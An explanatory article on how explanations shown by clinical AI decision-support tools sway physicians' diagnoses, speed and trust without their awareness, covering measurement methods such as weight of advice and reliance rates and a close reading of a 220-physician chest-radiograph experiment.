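# How AI explanations influence users without their noticing, and how to detect it

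## What does it mean for an AI explanation to influence a user unnoticed?

A decision-support system is a computer program that proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis, a dose or an estimate of risk, to a professional who makes the final decision. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence. Physicians cannot inspect the workings of a large statistical model, so developers often add an on-screen explanation that serves as a reason for the answer. Researchers have found that these explanations can change what physicians decide and how quickly they decide it, sometimes without a matching change in what the physicians say about the tool.

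*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes an experiment in which 220 physicians each read eight radiographs with advice from an AI tool. One radiograph came from a 63-year-old man who had gone to an emergency department with a cough, and the tool correctly suggested pneumonia in the upper lobe of his right lung. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious region. Others saw an older radiograph showing a typical example of the same pneumonia, with a note that the tool had found the two images similar. Across the eight radiographs, physicians who saw boxes were right more often when the tool was right, and they spent less time considering its advice. Yet the researchers found no reliable difference in how useful the two groups rated the tool. A hospital that had only asked its physicians how useful the tool was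 would have concluded that the type of explanation made no difference.

Equal ratings alone do not prove that users were unaware of an influence. Separating the parts of the situation helps clarify what the ratings could prove.

### Advice, explanation and reliance

AI advice is the answer that the system proposes, here "right upper lobe pneumonia". The explanation is whatever the system shows as a reason for that answer. Either one can influence a physician's judgment. If a hospital compares physicians who have no tool with physicians whose tool shows both a diagnosis and a heat map, and the second group does better, the heat map may have contributed nothing. Michigan Engineering, the University of Michigan's engineering school, describes a trial that avoids this problem. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory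 failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the AI model's decision appeared, half of the clinicians also received an explanation. Any difference between the two halves must come from the explanation or from chance.

An AI's explanation can also be right when its advice is wrong, or wrong when its advice is right. For example, a tool might correctly describe fluid at the base of a lung but give the wrong diagnosis based on it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares textual and visual explanations for medical images, reports that people performed worse when correct advice came with an explanation full of errors, and that correct explanations misled them into agreeing with incorrect advice.

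For images, a common form of explanation marks the regions that most influenced the model's prediction, using either a box or a heat map, a colour overlay that is stronger over more influential regions. On a photograph of a mole, the colour might gather along one edge. Other systems retrieve similar cases, such as photographs of earlier patients' moles. Others add text from a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to produce text. This text might describe the mole's irregular border and uneven colour. In one study of skin diagnosis, Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested heat maps, similar images and language-model text, alongside a version that gave only the model's prediction and its confidence, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

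Systems that work from patient records need other forms of explanation. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) produced three for a single model that estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

- A list of important variables (an "attribution" explanation) gives each measurement a score for how far it moved the prediction. In their example, the concentration of oxygen that the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average measurement did.
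- A counterfactual describes what would have to be different for the output to change. With a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure, the same patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk.
- A rule names conditions that are enough to hold the prediction in place. If lactate was above 1.4, heart rate above 92, and breathing rate and supplied oxygen also above set limits, then changes in the patient's other values would be unlikely to take the patient out of that top 5%.

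All three are local explanations, as is the box on the radiograph, because each accounts for one output about one patient. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. The older radiograph in the opening example is a little harder to classify because the tool picks it for this particular patient. The experimenters counted it as global because it conveys the tool's general procedure, which is to compare each new image with a typical example of the disease.

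Reliance means following AI advice, and researchers judge it by what the user does. A physician who says she distrusts the tool but signs off on its diagnosis every time is relying on it. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Which one applies depends on the correct diagnosis, which the physician doesn't know when she decides. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree will therefore reduce underreliance and increase overreliance. Which of the two matters more will depend on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

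### Four things a user can miss

An explanation influences a user unnoticed when it changes the user's decision, speed or trust without the user recognising the change. Users can fail to recognise it in several quite different ways, and an experiment that demonstrates one of these failures may provide no evidence about the others.

A user may not perceive the feature of an explanation that influences them at all. In a review of subliminal research, Epley and Savitsky (1999) define subliminal perception as the perception of stimuli below the threshold of conscious awareness. They distinguish it from subliminal persuasion, which also requires the stimulus to change someone's attitudes or behaviour. The review *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives an example in which participants followed a voice on one audio channel while sequences of tones played on another. They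 reported hearing no tones and afterwards could not tell the old sequences from new ones, but they liked the old ones better.

A box on a radiograph, by contrast, sits in plain view, and designers want physicians to look at it. At most, a physician might overlook a detail of it. In the study of 220 physicians, for instance, the boxes fitted more tightly when the tool reported high confidence, and someone could easily see a box without noticing how tight it was. But the clinical studies mostly concern people who saw the explanation and may have misjudged how it affected them.

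One such misjudgement is failing to notice that the explanation changed the decision. A physician looks at the box, diagnoses pneumonia, and believes she would have made the same diagnosis without it. She may be right, but nobody can check this for a single patient, because nobody can rerun the same decision with the box removed.

She may also know that the explanation influenced her but be wrong about how much, or in which direction. For example, she might think that a heat map made her more sceptical when it made her more compliant. Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to rank the five measurements that best indicated a patient's risk, let them revise the ranking after each explanation, and asked at the end how much each type of explanation had influenced them. Lists of important variables led to the most changes in rank (0.81 per explanation on average, against 0.68 for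 rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals), and the clinicians also rated them the most influential. So these clinicians could tell which type had influenced them most. On a scale from −2 to 2, however, their ratings for rules and counterfactuals averaged only 0.23 and 0.21, which the researchers could not distinguish from neutral, even though rankings had changed after those explanations too. Perhaps the clinicians overlooked the smaller effects, or perhaps a single general question, put to 39 people at the end of a long survey, is not sensitive enough to detect them.

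Finally, a user can know that an explanation changed her decision without knowing whether it helped. In the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% with advice and explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of the gains and losses must be due to chance, since anyone's accuracy can vary between two sets of images, so the figures do not show that explanations harmed 20 people. But an individual dermatologist cannot assume from the average that explanations help her. To find out, she would need the correct diagnoses for many cases. Strictly speaking, she has noticed that the explanations influence her, but whether they help matters just as much to her patients.

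### Why people may be unable to report an influence

Physicians may not be able to settle most of this by thinking back. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead from a stimulus to a judgement. On their account, when people explain a judgement, they infer whether the stimulus would plausibly produce such a response, then report that inference as though they had observed it.

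One of their demonstrations took place in a shop, under the guise of a consumer survey. The experimenters laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, although position, unlike knit, sheerness or weave, is not a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they then asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

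Nisbett and Wilson conceded some weaknesses in the stocking experiment. Position may have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who named something else may have been partly right. Some people may have suspected the truth and denied it to avoid looking foolish. The experiment also shows only that shoppers' explanations were wrong, not how shoppers came up with them.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gives better evidence on whether introspection reveals what influenced a judgement. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The two groups' answers were almost the same,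 with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 depending on the quality being rated. Both groups were accurate about what affected judgements of intelligence, where common sense is a good guide. But when participants rated how likeable, sympathetic or flexible the applicant seemed, their reports bore almost no relation to the true effects. This suggests that introspection added little to what people could guess without reading the file.

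Participants also made the opposite error, reporting an influence where none was detected. In another of the studies, students read a harrowing passage from a novel, and some received a version without its description of a baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Similarly, a physician could sincerely say that an explanation helped her when it did not.

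Psychologists have disputed how far this goes. Tom Stafford, in *Problems with Bargh's definition of unconscious* (Mind Hacks, 2014), objects to treating an influence as unconscious merely because people did not report it at the time. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected accurate reports when a stimulus is conspicuous and a plausible cause of the response. A box around a patch of lung is both, so a physician who says that the box guided her may well be correct. The format of the explanation is a harder case, because physicians think of a diagnosis as coming from the shadow on the lung, the patient's history and their own training. Most of them probably think it unlikely that a diagnosis would win more agreement when explained with a box than with an older radiograph, just as they would think it unlikely that the position of stockings on a table affects how people judge them.

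### Why it matters in both directions

Unnoticed influence is not bad in itself. If a box leads physicians to accept a correct diagnosis they would otherwise have rejected, the patient is better off even if no one can say why the physicians accepted it. Much good interface design presumably works this way.

Unnoticed influence becomes a problem when the AI's advice is wrong. Hospitals keep a physician in charge partly so that someone can catch the tool's errors, and an explanation that makes agreement easier can weaken that check without the physician feeling any less careful. Digital Health Insights (2026), reporting on the skin-diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues, raises the possibility that the mere presence of an explanation persuades users too much. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that some influences would disappear if people knew of them, since shoppers who were aware of the effect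 of position would try to overcome it. Similarly, a physician has no reason to resist the box's influence if she doesn't know about it.

Even knowing that, she could not correct for the box unless she also knew which way it shifts her judgment, roughly how much, and for which patients the shift is a mistake. A physician who knows only that boxes sway people, and so discounts every box she sees, loses the accuracy that boxes add when the tool is right.

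## How can an explanation's influence be measured without asking the user?

Nobody can rerun a single decision with the explanation removed, so researchers compare many decisions made with an explanation to many made without one. The comparison gives the explanations' average influence across a group of physicians and a set of cases.

### Which groups to compare

The best way to form the groups is at random. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of an AI tool. Everyone saw the tool's answer, and a random half also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most towards it. Some people are better than others at spotting fakes, and some distrust computers, but with random assignment only luck can put more of them in one group, and statisticians can calculate how large a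 difference luck is likely to produce.

Alternatively, the same people can work under both conditions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. This design compares each expert with herself, so differences in skill between experts don't distort the result. But by the second sitting the experts had also practised, and they may have remembered some images. Researchers can guard against this by reversing the order for half the participants, or by using two sets of images of matched difficulty and swapping which set comes with AI estimates.

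Rosbach and colleagues studied AI advice without explanations. An experiment on explanations needs to compare advice alone with advice plus an explanation, as the Michigan trial did. A third group with no AI would also show how much the advice influences users by itself.

Researchers can isolate an explanation's effect by comparing decisions made with an AI prediction and its explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies of clinicians and explainable AI, includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the influential regions. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the six percentage points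 between the first and last figures, and the researchers could not distinguish the other 0.8 from chance. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so even that 0.8 may have come from looking at the scan again rather than from the map.

A fourth group would see advice with an explanation that contains no information, such as "The system compared this image with the images it was trained on", which is true of every image. If physicians agree with the advice as often after this sentence as after a real explanation, then the content of the real explanation isn't persuading them, and they may just be responding to being given a reason.

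The empty explanation has to match the real one in length, position and style, or the comparison will also measure the effect of layout. It also has to be empty rather than wrong, because a box around the healthy lung gives an attentive physician grounds to doubt the tool and may mislead an inattentive one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, mentions an approach that varies the correctness of the explanation and of the advice separately. That is a good test of whether users notice bad explanations, but it doesn't show whether the mere presence of an explanation influences them.

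### How far an answer moves

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the user moved towards the advice. They record an answer before the advice appears and another afterwards, and calculate:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor intends to give a patient fluid at 100 ml/h and the AI's recommended rate is 200. If she sees only the recommendation, she settles on 150. She has moved 50 of the 100 ml/h between her rate and the AI's, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. If she also sees an explanation, she settles on 170, and the weight is 0.7. The explanation adds 0.2, or 20 ml/h. Since one doctor cannot make the same decision both with and without the explanation, in practice the two weights would be averages from two randomised groups.

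The final dose alone would be less informative. A user's final answer may be close to the model's because she moved a long way toward it or because she started there, and the advice had much influence only in the first case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) includes an experiment designed to address this problem.

A high weight can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk moved about 54% on average. They add that going halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a formula that relates the weight to how precise the user thinks the advice is. If people average the two numbers, weighting each by how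 precise they think it is, a weight of *w* implies that they treat the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. In the example, doctors with advice alone act as though the tool is exactly as precise as they are, and doctors who also see the explanation act as though it is 2.3 times as precise. Whether the extra weight is an improvement depends on how good the tool is.

The formula fails in some common situations. If the doctor's first answer is already 200, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If her first answer is 195 and she ends at 210, the weight is 3, although a change of 15 ml/h may mean very little. The weight is above 1 when someone overshoots the advice and below 0 when they move away from it. Many researchers replace such values with 1 or 0, which can hide how strongly people reacted, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

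Another version of the measure always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final answers by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final answer to the advice. Because it ignores direction, very different reactions can get the same score. In the fluid example, a doctor who goes from 100 to 125 scores 0.25, and so does one who reacts against the advice and drops to 50.

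Ignoring direction causes a further problem when the two answers are given two weeks apart. A pathologist might estimate 40% tumour cells the first time and 50% the second only because nobody is perfectly consistent. If the AI's estimate was 60%, she would score 0.5 even if she never looked at it.

Rosbach and colleagues therefore also used a regression, a statistical model that predicts the final answer from the first answer and the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate carried almost as much weight as the expert's own, and more under time pressure. This is better evidence, but some of the apparent influence may be shared accuracy, because the expert and the AI are both estimating the same true percentage. An expert's second guess would tend to agree somewhat with any decent AI's estimate, even if she had not seen it. A group that repeated the task with no AI would show how much of the agreement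 arises this way.

Recording a first answer can also change how people respond to the advice. A doctor who has typed "100 ml/h" has already thought about the case and may be reluctant to contradict herself. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends this design because people who see the advice together with the question have less reason to engage, which can make overreliance artificially high. That seems right for a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot. But a radiologist whose screen shows the box as soon as the image opens has no chance to form a first answer, so the results may understate the influence on her. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of participants for a first answer and comparing the two groups' final answers.

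### Separating right advice from wrong advice

None of these measures shows whether users changed their answers for good reasons. Suppose an explanation makes physicians five percentage points more likely to agree with any advice, right or wrong, and each case has only two possible answers. If the tool is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises by three points (four gained, one lost). If the tool is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. The explanation has the same effect on the physicians with either tool, and it doesn't help them distinguish good advice from bad.

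To detect an explanation's influence, researchers need to test each type of explanation with both correct and incorrect advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often participants responded appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the effect on agreement did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. Participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

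Good tools make few errors, so an experiment may have to oversample those errors. The tool in the hotel study was 86% accurate, which would have produced about two errors in the 16 reviews that each participant judged. Schemmer and colleagues instead chose eight reviews that the tool had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified. This makes the experiment less realistic, since users who notice that a tool fails half the time will probably become warier than users of the real one. The lack of feedback on those 16 reviews would have made the failures harder for participants to notice.

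With a first answer and both kinds of advice, researchers can calculate two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often users switch to the right answer, out of the cases where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often users keep the right answer, out of the cases where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

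Here is an invented example with 100 decisions in each group.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 5 |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 |

With advice alone, relative AI reliance is 8/20 (40%) and relative self-reliance is 7/10 (70%). Adding the explanation changes these to 12/20 (60%) and 5/10 (50%), so users accept correct advice more often but also reject wrong advice less often. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this and find a small improvement, from 70% to 72%. Agreement with the AI rises from 81% to 87%, but the user and the AI agreed from the start in 70 of the 100 cases, and agreement in those cases is weak evidence of influence.

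The choice of denominator greatly affects how alarming a result sounds. Rosbach and colleagues report that AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. Calculated that way, the rates for the invented groups are 3% and 5%. As a share of only the cases in which the AI could have overturned a correct answer, the same mistakes come to 30% and 50%.

In the hotel study, highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have been following the AI more often, because that would have reduced self-reliance significantly. This seems too strong, since the uncertainty in their figures means the true fall could be as large as ten points, about the size of the gain in AI reliance. Highlighting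 apparently changed people's behaviour with almost no change in their reported trust, which averaged 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale in the two conditions.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the important features. But they were worse at keeping a correct first answer than people who had no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. A researcher who measured only one rate could have concluded that examples were helpful or harmful, depending on which rate it was.

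Both rates leave out cases where the user's first answer and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because nobody can tell which of the two the user relied on. That is reasonable, but it means neither rate captures a kind of harm that matters in a hospital. If a physician and the tool both miss a fracture, a convincing explanation might stop her from taking the second look that would have found it.

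### Time, clicks and gaze

An explanation can also affect how users reach a decision, even when the decision stays the same. Software can record how long a user spends on the advice and whether she reopens the original image, and an eye tracker can record where she looks.

Decision time is the easiest of these to collect, but it may also be the easiest to misread. A physician who accepts a diagnosis in four seconds may have skipped checking it or may have recognised an obvious pneumonia. A longer time may reflect careful thought or just more text to read. Time is more informative when combined with whether the advice was correct, since agreeing faster with *wrong* advice is hard to regard as efficiency. The study of the 220 physicians included speed in its proposed measure of "simple trust".

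Reopening the source image is closer to what most people mean by checking, but a click shows only that the image was on the screen, and a physician who never clicks may have studied it properly at the start. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how often people followed AI advice, used its explanations, and used the underlying evidence. People who said they relied on the system more did follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.425), but self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Reported reliance correlated more weakly with using explanations (0.26), and people who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the system less. Using an explanation and using the evidence are therefore quite different activities, and a log that combines them as "engagement" would hide the difference.

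Eye tracking gives finer detail, such as whether a physician looked at the box before the rest of the lung, and for how long. It can't show what she concluded, because she might stare at a heat map when it convinces her or when it makes no sense. She can also notice a bright box without looking directly at it. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which would be hard to discover from ratings.

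All of these records are most useful as outcomes in a randomised comparison. If physicians with boxes reopen the image less often than physicians without them, the boxes are the likely cause. If all the physicians have boxes and those who reopen the image also reject more advice, they may have found errors when they reopened it, or they may have reopened it because they were already suspicious.

### Why 560 answers are not 560 people

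When 28 pathologists each judge 20 images, their 560 answers are not independent, because one pathologist may follow almost any advice and another almost none. If the first happens to be in the explanation group and researchers analyze her 20 answers as if they came from 20 people, her readiness to follow advice will look like an effect of the explanation.

As a rule of thumb, if each person gives *m* answers and two answers from the same person have a correlation of *r*, dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* gives the number of independent answers that would estimate the group's average about as precisely. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 560 answers carry about as much information as 117 answers from 117 people.

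A mixed-effects model can estimate the effect of interest, such as how much an explanation increases agreement with the AI, while allowing each clinician a different starting level of agreement. Repeated agreement from one clinician who habitually follows the AI is then not treated as independent evidence. The model can also account for differences between cases, because nearly everyone agrees with the AI on some images. It can even let the explanation's effect vary between clinicians, which matters if explanations help some dermatologists and hinder others.

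A model described as "mixed-effects" may not do all of this. The regression by Rosbach and colleagues gave each expert a separate starting level but did not do the same for each image. Their estimate is therefore a better guide to how other pathologists would respond to these 20 images than to how pathologists would respond to 20 different ones.

### What studies of clinicians have measured

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations for AI in medical imaging. Of the 33 studies that explicitly assessed trust or confidence, 24 reported that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy, 23 reported an improvement.

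The figure of 24 out of 33 describes what clinicians said, because most of these studies used rating scales or questionnaires. It therefore concerns trust as an attitude and not reliance, a distinction that Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) draw in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. Even for this attitude, an earlier review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found less positive results. Explanations raised trust in five of its ten studies, had no significant effect in three, and had varying effects in two. In one of the five, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust. They were reporting what caused their own attitude, which is the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson found unreliable.

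The 23 positive results out of 34 concern behaviour, but not all of them show that explanations improved on AI advice alone. Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with no AI at all as well as with unexplained AI. They count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as positive, although they note elsewhere that the explanation added nothing significant to the prediction. It is unclear how many of the other 22 results would still be positive in a comparison with advice alone. Of the remaining 11 studies, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found harm. In several of the mixed ones, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

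Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. That figure is worrying, but showing that the explanations were responsible would require a comparison group that received the AI's advice without explanations.

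The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias. They found only one that randomly assigned participants to separate groups after calculating how many were needed, and they acknowledge that its 118 participants were not medical experts.

The 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed all objectively measured over- or underreliance, but 20 of them tested novices. By contrast, 21 of the 51 studies of clinicians collected opinions or expert impressions of the explanations without measuring whether diagnoses changed.

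## What did the study of 220 physicians reading chest radiographs find?

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues ran the experiment, which included the case of the 63-year-old man with pneumonia, between April and September 2022 and published it in *Radiology* in November 2024. With 220 physicians, it was far larger than most studies of explanations in medical imaging, and it raised the question of whether explanations can influence physicians without their noticing. It took place before explanations written by language models were common, but researchers have since tested those too, for example in *Fool Me Once?* and *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*.

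### How the experiment worked

The researchers told the physicians that the advice they received came from ChestAId, a fictional deep-learning tool that was supposedly about as good as experts. Radiologists had chosen the eight cases and prepared the advice for an earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). Three radiologists on the new team made the explanations by hand.

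One of the eight radiographs was normal. The others showed pneumonia, fluid in the lungs, a hernia behind the heart, a broken rib, a dislocated collarbone and two cases of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Each physician received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two, which were chosen at random. For the broken rib, the incorrect advice was a diagnosis of a nodule in the lung.

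The study also randomly assigned each physician one type of explanation for all eight cases. Judging by the number of decisions in each group, about 97 physicians saw local explanations (the boxes) and about 120 saw global ones (the typical example images). The 220 physicians included 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine.

For each case, physicians read a short note about the patient and opened the radiograph in a viewer. When they were ready, they saw the advice, its explanation, and a stated confidence that the researchers had picked at random between 65% and 94%. They could reopen the radiograph before accepting the advice unchanged, editing it, or replacing it with their own diagnosis. Accepting took the least work in both groups, which probably made physicians somewhat more likely to agree with the advice than if they had started with a blank form.

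### Boxes helped when the advice was right

| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after correct advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses after incorrect advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on incorrect advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 7.5 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. In their statistical model, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.4 times as high with boxes.

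The advantage varied widely between cases, though. For the man with pneumonia, the two groups did about equally well (94% with boxes, 96% with example images). For the hernia, accuracy was 97% with boxes and 80% with example images, and for the broken rib it was 64% and 46%. Those two cases account for about 60% of the average gain. Gaube and colleagues included the hernia because radiograph readers often miss abnormalities behind the heart. A box shows physicians where to look, while an image of another patient's hernia is less helpful for that. With only eight cases, the average could have been quite different if the researchers had picked more pneumonias and fewer broken ribs.

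Accuracy was 69 points lower with incorrect advice than with correct advice in the group shown boxes, and 59 points lower in the group shown example images. Whether the advice was correct therefore mattered far more than the type of explanation.

Physicians with boxes did 2.5 points worse than the others on incorrect advice, but this difference is well within chance (p = 0.39). The published standard errors, about one point for each group, are too small. They match the standard deviation divided by the square root of all 1,735 decisions in the study, but these groups made only 191 and 238 decisions. Using those numbers instead gives standard errors of about three points. The true difference could then plausibly be anywhere from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, and the range would be a little wider after accounting for each physician having made two of these decisions. Physicians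 with boxes did worse on four of the eight cases and better on the other four.

A physician who rejected the incorrect advice but made a different mistake also counted as wrong, so 23.6% accuracy does not mean that the other 76.4% followed the tool. Gaube and colleagues had scored any disagreement with incorrect advice as correct, so accuracy in the two experiments is not directly comparable.

The 2021 experiment shows that physicians can overrely on advice even when the advice comes without a box or an example image. Participants saw only a diagnosis and written findings, yet 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians followed both pieces of incorrect advice they received.

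### When would boxes do more harm than good?

If boxes help with correct advice and hurt with incorrect advice, the better choice depends on how often the tool is right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which it is. Then:

expected accuracy = *p* × (accuracy with correct advice) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy with incorrect advice)

The simulated tool was right 75% of the time, so physicians' overall accuracy works out to about 75.5% with boxes (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6) and 70.5% with example images (0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1).

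The gain from boxes equals the loss when 7.5*p* = 2.5(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.25. On these estimates, boxes would lower accuracy only if the tool were wrong more than three-quarters of the time, and no hospital would knowingly use such a tool.

The 2.5-point loss from boxes when the advice is incorrect is the weakest part of this calculation. If the loss is really 11 points, the bad end of the plausible range, the break-even point rises to about 59%, and the advantage of boxes when 75% of the advice is correct shrinks from five points to about three. If boxes instead help when the advice is incorrect, they are better however often the advice is correct. So boxes are probably better than example images for any tool good enough to sell, at least if the only goal is to get as many diagnoses right as possible.

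That goal treats all errors alike, but mistakes physicians make after incorrect advice may do more harm, for instance because a confident wrong diagnosis stops anyone from looking further. If 75% of the advice is correct, the study's estimates imply that those mistakes would have to be nine times as harmful as the others to cancel the benefit of boxes. With the pessimistic figure of 11 points, they would only have to be twice as harmful. That ratio is plausible, so the uncertainty about incorrect advice matters in practice.

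### Speed and "simple trust"

Physicians with boxes spent about 17% less time considering the advice, or roughly four seconds less per case. The researchers found no sign that physicians in general took longer over incorrect advice than correct advice, as they might have if the errors had made them suspicious.

To capture speed and agreement together, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues proposed a measure called simple trust, which they describe as reliance without verification. They drew on the philosophers Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, whose *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019) sets out a layered model of trust in AI. According to *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), these philosophers hold that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring and control of whatever makes it reliable.

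They calculated it as the percentage by which a physician's diagnosis aligned with the advice, or diverged from it, per second of consideration. Treat full acceptance as 100% alignment and outright rejection as 100% divergence. Then:

- A physician who accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 100/10 = 10.
- One who accepts it after 25 seconds scores 4.
- One who rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10.

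Physicians shown boxes scored 1.32 higher on average than those shown example images. The difference was 1.37 when the advice was correct and 1.32 when it was incorrect. In an RSNA press release, Paul Yi, a senior author of the study, said that physicians given local explanations tended to trust the diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was accurate. His co-author Chien-Ming Huang called this trust a double-edged sword because it risks overreliance.

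But boxes might be faster simply because there is less to look at. A physician with a box looks at one radiograph with a rectangle on it, while a physician with an example image has to look at a second radiograph, read a sentence about it and compare the two. That takes longer however much she trusts the tool, but the measure counts the extra time as lower trust.

Reading time alone could plausibly produce a large part of the reported effect. For a rough estimate, suppose that every physician in both groups accepts correct advice and takes their group's average time from the table. Those with boxes would score 100/19.0 = 5.3 and those with example images 100/22.7 = 4.4, a gap of 0.9 even though both groups agree equally often. The real scores come from individual decisions, so one can't simply subtract 0.9 from the reported 1.37.

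The objection is most serious for incorrect advice. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was incorrect, so the difference in simple trust presumably comes mostly from speed. The warning that boxes may make physicians overrely on a mistaken tool is based on this difference. The study did not find that physicians with boxes made more errors after incorrect advice, though the warning may well be right.

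*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared explanations of an AI system that judges how far a cancer has spread. The type that generated the strongest trust in interviews also increased cognitive load. If that type was slow to read, a measure that treats speed as a sign of trust could rank it as the least trusted.

Researchers could separate the two by timing how long physicians take to read each explanation when they have no decision to make. They could also check which physicians reopened the radiograph after seeing the advice. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues recorded the total time each physician spent in the viewer, but used it as a control variable. If boxes made physicians less likely to go back to the radiograph, controlling for viewing time could hide part of the effect.

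### Stated confidence and expertise

When the advice was correct, the benefit of boxes also depended on the physician's specialty and the tool's stated confidence. Non-radiologists did better with boxes only when the tool reported high confidence (80% or more), while radiologists did detectably better with them only when it reported low confidence.

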